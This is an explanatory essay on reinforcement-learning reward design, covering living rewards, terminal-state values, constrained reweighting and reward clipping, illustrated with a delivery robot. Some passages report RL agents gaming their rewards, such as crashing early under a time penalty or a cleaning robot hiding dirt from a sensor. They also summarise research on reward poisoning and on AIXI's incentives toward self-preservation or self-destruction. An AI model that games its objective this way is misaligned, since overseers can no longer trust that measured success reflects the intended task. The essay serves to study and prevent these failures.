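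The constant is a particular problem when a program learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, a constant added to every step cancels out, so it can't be inferred from the choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) warns that this arbitrary constant can then determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy it describes is to continue every finished episode with steps that earn 0. A person can then compare a clip of a delivery followed by these steps with an equally long clip of wandering, and the choice provides evidence about the constant.

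### The exchange that changes nothing

To add c without changing the ranking, the designer has to make up for the steps that a shorter episode misses. An episode that ends at step T misses c at every later step. Seen from step T, those missing rewards are worth γc + γ²c + … = γc/(1 − γ). If the designer adds this amount to the reward on the final step, the total change to the return is

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ × γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ).

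The change in return does not depend on T, so it is the same for every policy. The exchange is a case of potential-based shaping, where the potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state and, as Grześ's rule requires, zero in terminal states.

If the living reward changes from +1 to −0.1 at γ = 0.99, c is −1.1 and the adjustment is 0.99 × (−1.1)/0.01 = −108.9, so every terminal reward must fall by 108.9. The delivery robot's bonus of 10 becomes −98.9, its crash reward of −5 becomes −113.9, and running out of time, which used to carry no terminal reward, now carries one of −108.9. The new reward function ranks every policy exactly as the old one did, so wandering still ranks above delivering.

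Without discounting, no fixed adjustment works, because the missing steps would add up to an infinite amount. If episodes have a limit of N steps, the designer can instead add c(N − T) on the final step, which is c for each step left before the limit. The table compares the robot's undiscounted returns under this adjustment with its returns when only the constant is changed.

| Behaviour | +1 per step | −0.1 per step, with adjusted terminal rewards | −0.1 per step alone |
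|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 8 | 18 | −92 | 9.2 |
| Wander or stand idle for 100 steps | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| Crash at step 2 | −3 | −113 | −5.2 |

The exact exchange can also be used to measure how much the simple swap changes the goal. At γ = 0.99, switching the living reward to −0.1 and leaving the terminal rewards alone gives the same ranking as keeping the original living reward and giving the robot an extra reward of 108.9 whenever the episode ends, even if it ends in a crash. This changes the goal, though the designer may well have intended that change.

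### The delivery robot after the swap

With the time penalty, delivering earns 9.2 and wandering earns −10, so the swap fixes the comparison the designer wanted to fix. But crashing at step 2 now earns −5.2, more than the −10 for standing idle, even though the designer wanted to keep idling above crashing.

The designer may not notice the reversal, because a fully trained robot with a clear route will deliver, which earns the most. The reversal matters when the robot is half-trained or someone has locked the door, because its best remaining option is then to crash as soon as possible. The indifference point has also moved from about 4.9 to (−10 + 5.2)/(9.2 + 5.2) = −1/3. Both values are impossible, but the new one is below zero, so attempting a delivery now ranks above idling even if the attempt is certain to end in an early crash.

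The general condition is simple. Let the time penalty be p per step, the crash penalty K and the limit N steps. Crashing at step k returns −pk − K, while idling returns −pN. Idling ranks higher when

K > p(N − k).

For idling to score higher than crashing, the crash penalty must exceed the time penalty per step multiplied by the number of steps the crash would save. A crash at step 2 saves 98 steps, whose time penalties total 9.8, but the crash penalty is only 5. Crashing therefore scores higher than idling at any time before step 50, when the penalties for the remaining steps total exactly 5. A crash penalty above 9.9 would make idling score higher than any possible crash, but it would also change how much risk is worth taking to make a delivery.

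Edits that don't change any reward can also break this condition. If the designer extends the limit from 100 steps to 1,000, a crash can save 999 steps, so the crash penalty has to exceed 99.9. Shortening the time step has a similar effect.

With discounting, the time penalties that a crash avoids total at most p/(1 − γ), however long the episode. A crash penalty of that size is therefore always enough to keep idling better than crashing. For p = 0.1, this is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999.

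In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat study tasks that give a reward of r on every step except the one that reaches the goal, which gives a different reward. An agent that never reaches the goal receives a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the goal reward is larger than this total, the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal; if it is smaller, the best policy avoids the goal and otherwise acts at random.

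The comparison works for any kind of ending. At γ = 0.99, the robot's old reward sets the threshold at 100, while the final reward is 11 for a delivery and −4 for a crash, so never finishing is better than either. The time penalty lowers the threshold to −10 and the final rewards to 9.9 and −5.1, so both endings are better than never finishing. A repair has to put the threshold between the two final rewards, so that a delivery is better than never finishing and a crash is worse. A per-step reward of zero would do this, with the threshold at 0 and final rewards of 10 and −5.

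### The zero after the end

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies because the value assigned to what follows the end of an episode stays at zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe termination as entering a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Many learning programs implement this implicitly. They estimate a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and omit the second term when an episode ends. The agent therefore compares continuing with a value of zero, even though the designer never entered that value.

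Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that the zero value assigned to terminal states is neutral only if rewards average about zero. If rewards are mostly negative, ending looks better than carrying on, even when the ending is a failure, and if they are mostly positive, ending looks worse, even when it is a success. Kobayashi tested this by training agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. Subtracting 10, the highest reward available, from the reward at every step lowered the agents' score on the original reward from 5,501 to 36 with one learning algorithm and from 8,662 to 36 with another. In a separate test, a real robot hanging from a bar had to swing under a reward that was always negative. Episodes ended in failure if a motor drew too much current, and the robot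 learned to reach that point as fast as possible. Kobayashi still repeats the claim that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which overlooks the fixed zero at terminal states.

A designer can replace the hidden zero with an explicit reward for the ended state. If that state gives a reward of d per step for ever, reaching it is worth d/(1 − γ). Adding c to every reward, including d, then shifts all returns equally, so their ranking does not change. In the robot's case, the ended state would need a reward of −1.1 per step after the swap. The discounted sum of these rewards is −110, and discounting it by one more step gives −108.9, as in the exact exchange. The designer can also give different endings different values, for example by making a crashed state worse than idling for ever and a delivered state better.

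Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating the value of the ended state as a setting to tune. The reason is easiest to see in a task without chance events that pays a constant r per step. If the ended state is worth V, an episode of T steps returns

r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ × [V − r/(1 − γ)].

The only part that depends on T is γᵀ, which shrinks as the episode gets longer. Shorter episodes therefore rank higher if V is greater than r/(1 − γ), and longer ones rank higher if V is less. If the two are equal, length makes no difference. Setting V on the wrong side of this threshold reverses the order of every pair of episodes with different lengths.

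The designer also has to decide whether running out of time counts as an ending. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that are limited in time from tasks where the limit only makes training more convenient. For the second kind, they argue, the program should add the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, as it does at any other step, instead of using zero. This choice can determine whether a repair works. Suppose the delivery robot has a crash penalty of 8, a time penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Crashing at step 2 returns about −8.1. If the limit of 100 steps is a true ending, idling returns −6.3 and ranks above crashing. If the program treats the task as continuing past the limit, idling returns −10 and ranks below crashing.

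### Reward ranges and self-preservation

The zero reward after the end has the same effect on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever.

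Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has an expected return above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and an action leading to certain, immediate death is available, the agent takes it. Both proofs compare death, which is worth zero, with the alternatives, which are worth more in the first case and less in the second. Subtracting 1 from rewards that run from 0 to 1 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Giving the death state an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others prevents this reversal.

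The theorems cover certain death but not a small risk of it, and they assume that rewards do not mix positive and negative values. They do not cover a robot with a time penalty and a large enough crash penalty, because the crash itself has a negative reward.

Martin and colleagues also show that positive rewards do not guarantee caution in an agent that has to learn about its environment. AIXI gets evidence only from the steps it survives, so along the path it actually takes, its estimate of the probability of death falls towards zero, however high the true risk. It can still expect to die from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Ordinary training mostly avoids this problem because the program records each crash and starts a new episode.

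They suggest that a negative reward range could serve as a safety device, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself as soon as it could, before it improved itself into something dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give the agent a relatively safe way to end its own operation. The delivery robot illustrates this difficulty on a small scale, because the quickest way for it to finish is to crash.

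### Rewarding the goal or charging for each step

Since a step reward of zero would put the robot's three outcomes in the right order, a designer might ask whether a time penalty is necessary at all. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, compares two common ways to reward an agent for finding a short path. The goal-reward representation pays 1 for the action that reaches the goal and 0 for every other action. The action-penalty representation pays −1 for every action. For γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows:

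| Steps to the goal | Goal reward, no discounting | Goal reward, discounted | Action penalty, no discounting | Action penalty, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.93 | −8 | −7.7 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.86 | −16 | −14.9 |
| Never arrives | 0 | 0 | No lower limit | −100 |

Without discounting, a goal reward is worth the same whether the agent takes a short path or a long one. Discounting favours the short path because each extra step shrinks the reward by 1 per cent. Koenig's work on planning suggests that an agent maximising the discounted goal reward behaves as if every step carried a 1 per cent chance of ending the run with nothing, so it tries to reach the goal quickly.

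In fact, the two discounted columns rank all policies identically. The exact exchange explains why. For an episode that reaches the goal in T steps, the action penalties add up to

−(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ) + [γ/(1 − γ)] × γᵀ⁻¹.

The last factor, γᵀ⁻¹, is the discounted goal reward. At γ = 0.99, the action-penalty return is 99 times the goal-reward return, minus 100. If the task discounts later rewards and can end only at the goal, replacing a goal reward with a time penalty does not change the ranking.

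The two representations are no longer equivalent if an episode can also end in a crash and neither has a separate reward for crashing. The goal reward gives 0 both for crashing and for never reaching the goal. The action penalty gives −1 for crashing on the first step, which is better than the −7.7 for an eight-step trip to the goal. The best policy under the action penalty is then to end the episode in as few steps as possible, even by crashing.

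If the designer removes the delivery robot's living reward and discounts by 0.99, delivering at step 8 returns 9.3, idling returns 0 and crashing at step 2 returns about −5. Discounting already puts considerable pressure on the robot to hurry, because each step of delay reduces the value of a bonus of 10 by about 0.1, much the same as the proposed time penalty. This pressure can outweigh a living reward below about 0.10 per step. But discounting hurries an agent only when it expects a positive return. An idle robot loses nothing by waiting, and a robot that is going to crash does better by crashing later, since a crash 300 steps away counts for only about 5 per cent of its penalty.

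Discounting can also hide the penalty for never finishing. Yin and colleagues construct a task in which the agent receives −1 for moving from the start to a second state, where it can either leave for a reward of −1 or return to the start for a reward of γ. With γ = 0.9, each round trip has a total reward of −0.1, so the undiscounted return from circling forever falls without limit, while leaving gives −2. But the discounted return is −1 for circling and −1.9 for leaving. This reversal occurs however close γ is to 1, because the reward for going back rises with γ. Giving the terminal state a value of 2/γ, or about 2.2, raises the discounted return for leaving to −0.1, which makes leaving better than circling.

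### What the constant does to exploration

Designers often add a time penalty to speed up training, and it can do so even when it doesn't change how policies rank. Koenig analyses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the expected return for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, they stay at zero until it first gets there, so it wanders at random, and the average time to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty of 1 per action, the estimate for an action falls once the agent has tried it, so the agent favours actions it has not tried.

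Koenig and Simmons report in *Exploration with and without a Map* that, with the penalty, the worst-case number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of states, n. They give an example in which any algorithm with no initial information about the effects of its actions can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out crashes.

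Koenig and Simmons (1996) show in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a designer can also make the search tractable by changing the initial estimates instead of the reward. Matignon and colleagues put the threshold for these estimates at r/(1 − γ), which also determines whether the goal is worth reaching. If the estimates start above the threshold, states the agent has visited look worse than new ones, and it explores systematically. If they start below it, familiar states look better, and the agent keeps returning to them. In a maze of 400 cells, agents that started above the threshold found the goal sooner in early trials than agents that started at it, but they kept exploring and took longer routes later. The researchers reported no results for estimates below the threshold because those agents took too long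 to reach the goal.

The delivery robot's swap moves this line from 100 to −10. If the robot's estimates start at zero, they are now above the line instead of far below it, so the robot explores more widely, but its goal has also changed. A designer who sees training improve after the swap cannot tell which change was responsible. Keeping the step reward at zero and starting the estimates slightly above zero would encourage exploration without giving the robot a reason to crash, and the effect of the starting estimates fades during training.

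## Theory: how far reward weights can be moved

Replacing the living reward with a time penalty fixed one comparison for the delivery robot and broke another. A designer can avoid this through constrained reweighting, which means listing all the comparisons first and then changing the weights only within the region where every comparison holds.

### The smallest change that satisfies the list

The method relies on the return being a weighted sum. Each behaviour has a total for everything the reward measures, and the weights turn these totals into a return. For the delivery robot, with a time penalty of p per step, a delivery bonus of b and a crash penalty of K,

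J = −p × (steps) + b × (deliveries) − K × (crashes).

If chance plays a part, the totals are averages over many episodes. For any two behaviours A and B, the statement "A ranks above B" is then a linear inequality in the weights. Write wᵢ for the weight on term i, wᵢ⁰ for its value before the repair, and fᵢ(A) for A's total on that term. The smallest repair solves this problem:

minimise Σ [(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)/sᵢ]²

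subject to Σ wᵢ × [fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)] ≥ m for every comparison "A above B".

Here m is the margin by which A must lead, and sᵢ is the unit in which the designer measures changes to weight i. Standard solvers find the answer quickly if one exists.

Each inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and the feasible region is what remains. If two sets of weights satisfy every inequality, any weighted average of them does too, so a designer can move gradually from one acceptable setting to another without passing through an unacceptable one. This does not apply to the discount factor or the rules for ending an episode, because changing those changes the totals that the weights multiply.

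Without a margin, setting every weight to zero would satisfy everything on the list, because every item would be a tie. Scaling up all the weights widens every gap, so the margin constrains the weights only if the designer fixes one of them. For the robot, suppose the delivery bonus stays at 10.

| Comparison | Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 8 above wandering for 100 steps | 10 + 92p > 0 | A living reward must be below 0.109 |
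| Idle for 100 steps above crashing at step 2 | K > 98p | The crash penalty must outweigh 98 steps of time penalty |
| Deliver at step 8 above delivering at step 100 | 92p > 0 | The step reward must be negative |

The time penalty of 0.1 and crash penalty of 5 satisfy the first and third inequalities but not the second. Either the crash penalty has to rise above 9.8, or it can stay at 5 while the time penalty falls below 5/98, about 0.051. The designer can also change both. With a margin of 1, the possible repairs include:

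| What the designer minimises or allows | Time penalty | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the crash penalty may change | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| Only the time penalty may change | 0.041 | 5 |
| Smallest change in the raw numbers | 0.041 | 5.001 |
| Smallest change as a proportion of each old weight | 0.053 | 6.20 |

The raw measure puts almost all of the change on the time penalty, because that weight is a small number that is applied up to 100 times. Which change counts as smallest therefore depends on the units, and the designer should choose them deliberately. If the time penalty already reflects a real cost, such as a driver's wages, it makes sense to keep it fixed and change only the crash penalty.

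The program enforces only the comparisons on the list. If the designer had left out the third one, the program would have accepted a living reward of 0.05, and the robot would have earned the most by delivering at the last possible moment. Abel and colleagues reduce this danger in small environments by generating the comparisons automatically. Their algorithm compares the acceptable policies with every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, and looks for the reward that gives the largest margin. It can set the reward in each state separately, which gives it far more freedom than a designer with three weights. However, it needs rewards that can take any value. If they must come from a fixed, finite set, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

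### The right ranking with the wrong risk

A repair can satisfy the whole list and still make the robot reckless. With a crash penalty just above 9.8, idling ranks only just above crashing, so the indifference point is barely above zero and almost any chance of a delivery justifies an attempt. The smallest proportional change in the table gives an indifference point of about 6 per cent. A smallest-change program stops as soon as it reaches the required margin, so it tends to produce rewards that make the robot reckless unless the list covers risk.

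Raising the crash penalty to 20 puts idling well ahead of crashing, with returns of −10 and −20.2. The indifference point is then

(−10 + 20.2)/(9.2 + 20.2) = 35 per cent.

The robot should therefore attempt a delivery even if it expects to crash on nearly two trips in three. For an indifference point of q, with the time penalty at 0.1, the crash penalty has to be

K = 9.8 + 19.2 × q/(1 − q).

The 9.8 cancels the time penalties that the agent avoids by crashing, and 19.2 is how much more reward the agent gets for a delivery than for idling. The last factor is the odds of success that the designer requires.

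| Success rate at which trying and idling are equal | Crash penalty |
|---|---|
| 35% | 20 |
| 50% | 29 |
| 90% | 183 |
| 99% | 1,911 |
| 99.9% | 19,191 |

Even without the time penalty, requiring a success rate of 99.9 per cent would still take a crash penalty of 9,990. The designer can add the risk requirement to the program, because "idling ranks at least as high as a gamble with success rate q" is also linear in the weights.

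A penalty of 19,191 may accurately reflect what the designer wants, but it can make training harder. A half-trained robot that crashes on one trip in ten earns more reward by idling, so it may stop practising before it learns to deliver safely.

Conventional rewards can miss the intended level of caution even in simple tasks. In one experiment on their grid with the goal and the fire, Abel and colleagues had the agent slip sideways on 35 per cent of its moves and looked for policies that stay extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on a reward from their algorithm learned such a policy quickly, while agents trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire behaved slightly differently on average.

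### When no weights satisfy the list

Sometimes the feasible region is empty. The designer may have restricted the weights too much, for example by fixing the time penalty at 0.1 and capping the crash penalty at 9. If the region is still empty when every weight is free to move, no weighting of the reward's existing terms can satisfy all the comparisons.

The usual remedy is to add a missing feature. Suppose the designer would rather the robot bump into a cardboard box at step 2 than stand idle all day, but would rather it stand idle than hit a person. If the reward has one term for all collisions, the collision penalty K must be both below 98p and above it, which is impossible. The designer can fix this by splitting the term in two. With a time penalty of p = 0.1, a penalty of 5 for boxes and 20 for people puts all three outcomes in the right order.

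Other goals remain impossible to specify even if the designer can set a separate reward for every state and action. Suppose a robot leaves a building through door A or door B and later returns through either, and the owner wants it to use different doors each way. Returning through B must earn more than returning through A if the robot left through A, and less if it left through B. If the robot's state doesn't record which door it left through, returning through a given door always earns the same reward, so both conditions can't be met. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

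*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal ones under some reward. Each state must have its own list of acceptable actions, and the set must contain exactly the policies that choose only from those lists. The two-door task fails this condition because A and B are both acceptable at each door, but some combinations of them are not. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails, because any reward that makes the even mixture optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

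Abel and colleagues found such goals in nearly all the small environments they tested, most of which had four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each environment and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results may not carry over to realistic tasks, where designers do not choose acceptable policies at random.

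One solution is to add memory to the state. If the robot's state records which door it left by, a reward of 1 for returning through the other door expresses the task. Another solution is to give the reward several separate components instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such a reward can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

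### Changing rewards state by state

Much of the research on finding the smallest change to a reward function began with attacks. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards as little as possible to make the agent adopt a policy the attacker wants. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) apply the same approach for a designer who wants to rule out certain actions. They look for the smallest change that makes every near-optimal policy avoid those actions, while also favouring policies that perform well on the original reward.

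When actions do not affect what happens next, the solution is simple. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a forbidden action that earns 10 and a permitted one that earns 4, and the permitted action must earn 0.1 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change moves both rewards by the same amount, lowering the forbidden action's reward to 6.95 and raising the permitted action's to 7.05.

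The problem is NP-hard in general, and so is finding a good approximation. This is because the designer has specified which actions to avoid but not which of the remaining policies should earn the most reward, and there can be exponentially many such policies. The robot's list is easier to handle because it includes both sides of every comparison.

The smallest change to the rewards may also lead to worse behaviour. In one of the researchers' test environments, three goals gave rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbade the action leading to the goal worth 50. The search algorithm steered the agent to the goal worth 5, because steering it to the goal worth 10 required a larger change to the rewards. A designer can give performance more weight in the calculation, but must then choose that weight as well.

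Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from similar inequalities but look for a reward that speeds up learning and is easy to read, rather than for the smallest change. Their method allows non-zero rewards in only a limited number of states besides the goals, and chooses the values that make the difference between good and bad actions appear soonest. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the old one. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes this requirement as a relaxation of potential-based shaping, since some of the old optimal policies may no longer be optimal.

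The method requires the designer to know how the environment works and which actions are best, so it suits someone teaching an agent a task whose solution is already known. It also preserves only the top of the ranking, so the order of lower-ranked options can change.

### Penalties that are large enough

A designer who mainly wants to avoid one kind of disaster may want a penalty that is certain to be large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, every optimal policy is safe if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. The threshold depends on the other rewards, the discount factor and the longest possible delay between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening.

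The delay matters because discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the decision that caused the failure. If a robot loses its brakes 50 steps before it hits a wall, the crash penalty counts for about 61 per cent of its full size at γ = 0.99, but only 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.9.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest rewards for a step, and D the greatest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. Their measure of controllability, C, is the smallest difference that a choice between policies makes to the chance of ending safely. It equals 1 if chance plays no part. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be below

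(R_min − R_max) × D/C,

or below R_min if that is lower. The best policy will then make the chance of an unsafe ending as small as possible.

For the delivery robot, rewards excluding the crash range from −0.1 to 9.9. If running out of time counts as a safe ending, D is 100 and the formula gives −1,000. A crash penalty of 500 is already far more than the robot needs to prefer idling to crashing, which contradicts Nangue Tasse and colleagues' further claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's leaves the best policy unsafe. The formula is best treated as giving a sufficient penalty, not the smallest one.

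It also replaces the designer's acceptable risk with the lowest possible risk, which makes sense for a reactor but not for a parcel service. If every delivery carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash, C is 0.001 and the penalty rises to a million. The robot then never delivers, because standing idle is safer.

Working out D and C is impractical in large environments, so the researchers let the agent estimate the penalty. It tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In a small grid with lava, they compared this learned penalty with fixed penalties of up to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training, while the learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same calculation for unsafe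 transitions and reports that it produced safe policies in complex control tasks.

If the training algorithm rewards randomness, no finite penalty removes all risk, because the agent keeps some chance of taking every action. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can still reduce the risk below any chosen positive level. However, the theorem uses discounted risk, so later crashes count for less. At γ = 0.99, a 2 per cent chance of a crash at step 300 counts as a risk of about 0.1 per cent.

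### Tiered Reward

Some rules for choosing weights need no knowledge of how the environment behaves. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort states into tiers, such as obstacles, ordinary states and goals. For these three tiers, the rewards must satisfy

r(obstacle) < r(ordinary)/(1 − γ) < r(goal),

where obstacles and goals both end the task. The middle term is the return from wandering for ever, the same threshold that Matignon and colleagues use.

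They prove that the best policy under such a reward is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well at every point in time on both the chance of having reached the goal and the chance of having avoided obstacles, and better on at least one of them at some point. Putting the three rewards in the right order does not ensure this. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid with lava, all ranking lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal, and 90.5 per cent of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

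One of the paper's examples gives rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary cells and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Wandering for ever is worth −9, so the agent does better to enter the lava, which is worth −1. Another example uses rewards of −1, −0.1 and 1, which makes entering lava and wandering for ever equally bad. These rewards narrowly fail the condition but still produce a Pareto-optimal policy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

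With the delivery robot's time penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 5 fails the test and a penalty of 20 passes, although the indifference point for a penalty of 20 is still about 35 per cent. Pareto-optimality excludes policies that are worse in every respect, but a timid policy and a reckless one can both be Pareto-optimal.

The required penalties grow quickly as tiers are added. The extended rule requires all rewards to be zero or negative, and each tier's reward to be less than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. With six tiers, γ = 0.99 and a reward of −0.1 per step for the second-best tier, the worst tier's reward must be below −10 million.

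### Setting a limit instead of a weight

All these methods require the designer to choose how much reward to subtract for a crash. Often the designer instead knows what crash rate is acceptable, and a constrained decision process lets them specify that rate directly. The agent maximises the expected return J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as the number of crashes per trip, at or below a limit d. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formulates this as one reward to maximise and several others that serve as requirements.

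Training programs usually turn the problem back into a single reward by maximising

J_R − λ × (J_C − d).

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the crash penalty. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary task, so standard learning algorithms apply. But the program adjusts λ during training. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that λ falls while the agent respects the limit, which lets training concentrate on the main reward. It rises while the agent breaks the limit.

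Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast or slowly, any crash happens at step 2, and the designer allows one crash per 1,000 trips.

| Driving | Steps | Chance of a crash | Return before any crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 1% | 9.1 |
| Slow | 20 | 0.05% | 8.0 |

Slow driving ranks higher only if the crash penalty exceeds about 117. A designer who sets the penalty at 20 gets a fast robot that crashes at ten times the acceptable rate. If the designer sets a limit on the crash rate instead, the penalty λ rises until it passes 117 and the robot slows down. If a detour lengthens the slow route to 30 steps, the penalty must exceed about 222, but the designer's limit stays the same.

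Designers can therefore express their intent better with a limit when the requirement comes in its own units, such as crashes per trip, and the right weight depends on details that may change. A weight is better for trade-offs, such as a minute of delay against a unit of electricity. It is also better when further improvement is always valuable, because a limit doesn't reward the agent for reducing risk below it. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising and the agent may give up the task entirely.

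The adjustment can also be unstable. Once the robot drives slowly, its crash rate is below the limit, so λ drops below 117 and fast driving becomes best again. The policy with the highest reward within the limit is a mixture, with fast driving on about one trip in 19 and slow driving on the rest. This policy crashes as often as the limit allows, which the designer may not have intended.

Researchers also use multipliers for other purposes, such as limiting the length of language models' answers. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses one to keep exploration bonuses from changing the task. It requires an agent trained with the bonus to earn as much task reward as one trained without it. If the agent earns less, the multiplier raises the weight on the task reward. The bonus helps in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards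 are rare, but hurts in James Bond. In both games, the method matched the better of training with or without the bonus, and it performed consistently well across 61 games.

### Why an average limit permits rare disasters

The limit in a constrained decision process normally applies to an average over episodes. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day can have ten crashes a day and stay within a limit of one crash per 1,000 trips. The designer could instead limit average damage to 1 unit per trip. A scratch that does 1 unit of damage on every trip would then use the same allowance as a fire that does 10,000 units on one trip in 10,000, though the designer would probably accept the scratches and not the fire.

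A training program may not keep even the average cost within its limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and tested two constrained algorithms in a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, both had fairly high failure rates. The researchers' own penalty method failed far less often but earned lower returns.

To bound every episode, the designer needs a hard cap. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows how this works in a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor cannot tell the difference. The cost counts each unit that the robot hides, plus any unit it is still carrying at the end. In every episode,

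sensor score = dirt delivered + cost,

where the score counts the cells that the robot has made look clean. If the designer prevents the cost from exceeding a cap, the amount delivered can never fall short of the sensor score by more than that cap.

Osei trained the robot with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, not a hard cap. The robot trained on the sensor alone hid two units and delivered none. The robot trained with the penalty and with demonstrations of proper cleaning hid none and delivered two, but it ended the episode carrying a third unit. The penalty reduced the cost without eliminating it. The experiment used a single layout, so it illustrates the difference between a penalty and a cap but is weak evidence of how well either works elsewhere.

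A cap is easy to enforce when the program can block the action that counts toward it, such as covering dirt with a rug. But blocking actions cannot prevent a crash once the wheels have lost their grip on an icy road. Osei also suggests ending the episode when the robot reaches the cap, but under a time penalty the robot might gain from ending early.

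## Experiments on clipping and normalising rewards

If the delivery robot stops learning after its designer sets the crash penalty to the calculated value of 1,911, the size of the penalty may be the cause. Most learning programs change the agent more when rewards are larger, so a learning rate (the setting for the size of each change) that suits rewards of about 1 can be far too high for rewards of about 1,000. Programs therefore often clip or normalise rewards before the agent receives them. The training code usually does this outside the reward function, but it still changes the agent's rewards.

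### One learning rate for rewards of every size

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem with a task that has nine states in a row. The agent starts in the middle, loses 1 for each step left, gains a little for each step right and gets a bonus of 9 at the right-hand end. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant keeps the ranking of policies, but it changed what the agent learned in 5,000 steps, and performance dropped quickly when the constant was much larger or smaller than 1. In a task this small, the researchers could have chosen a new learning rate for each scale, but they note that this is not enough for larger problems.

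Neural networks are especially sensitive to the scale of the values they have to predict. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling these values doubles both a network's errors and the weights in its last layer. The changes to the earlier layers depend on the product of these errors and weights, so they quadruple.

### Clipping in Atari games

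In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) to play dozens of Atari 2600 games with the same settings for each. No reward in Pong is larger than 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, so the researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

Clipping makes no difference in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth 1,600 both become worth 1. Most Atari rewards are larger than 1, so the agent learns to maximise how often it scores instead of how much, as van Hasselt and colleagues explain.

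Clipping is still a common default. In June 2026, *Atari Wrappers*, part of the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, listed it as on unless the user turns it off. This version keeps only the sign of each reward, so it also enlarges small rewards, turning 0.1 into 1.

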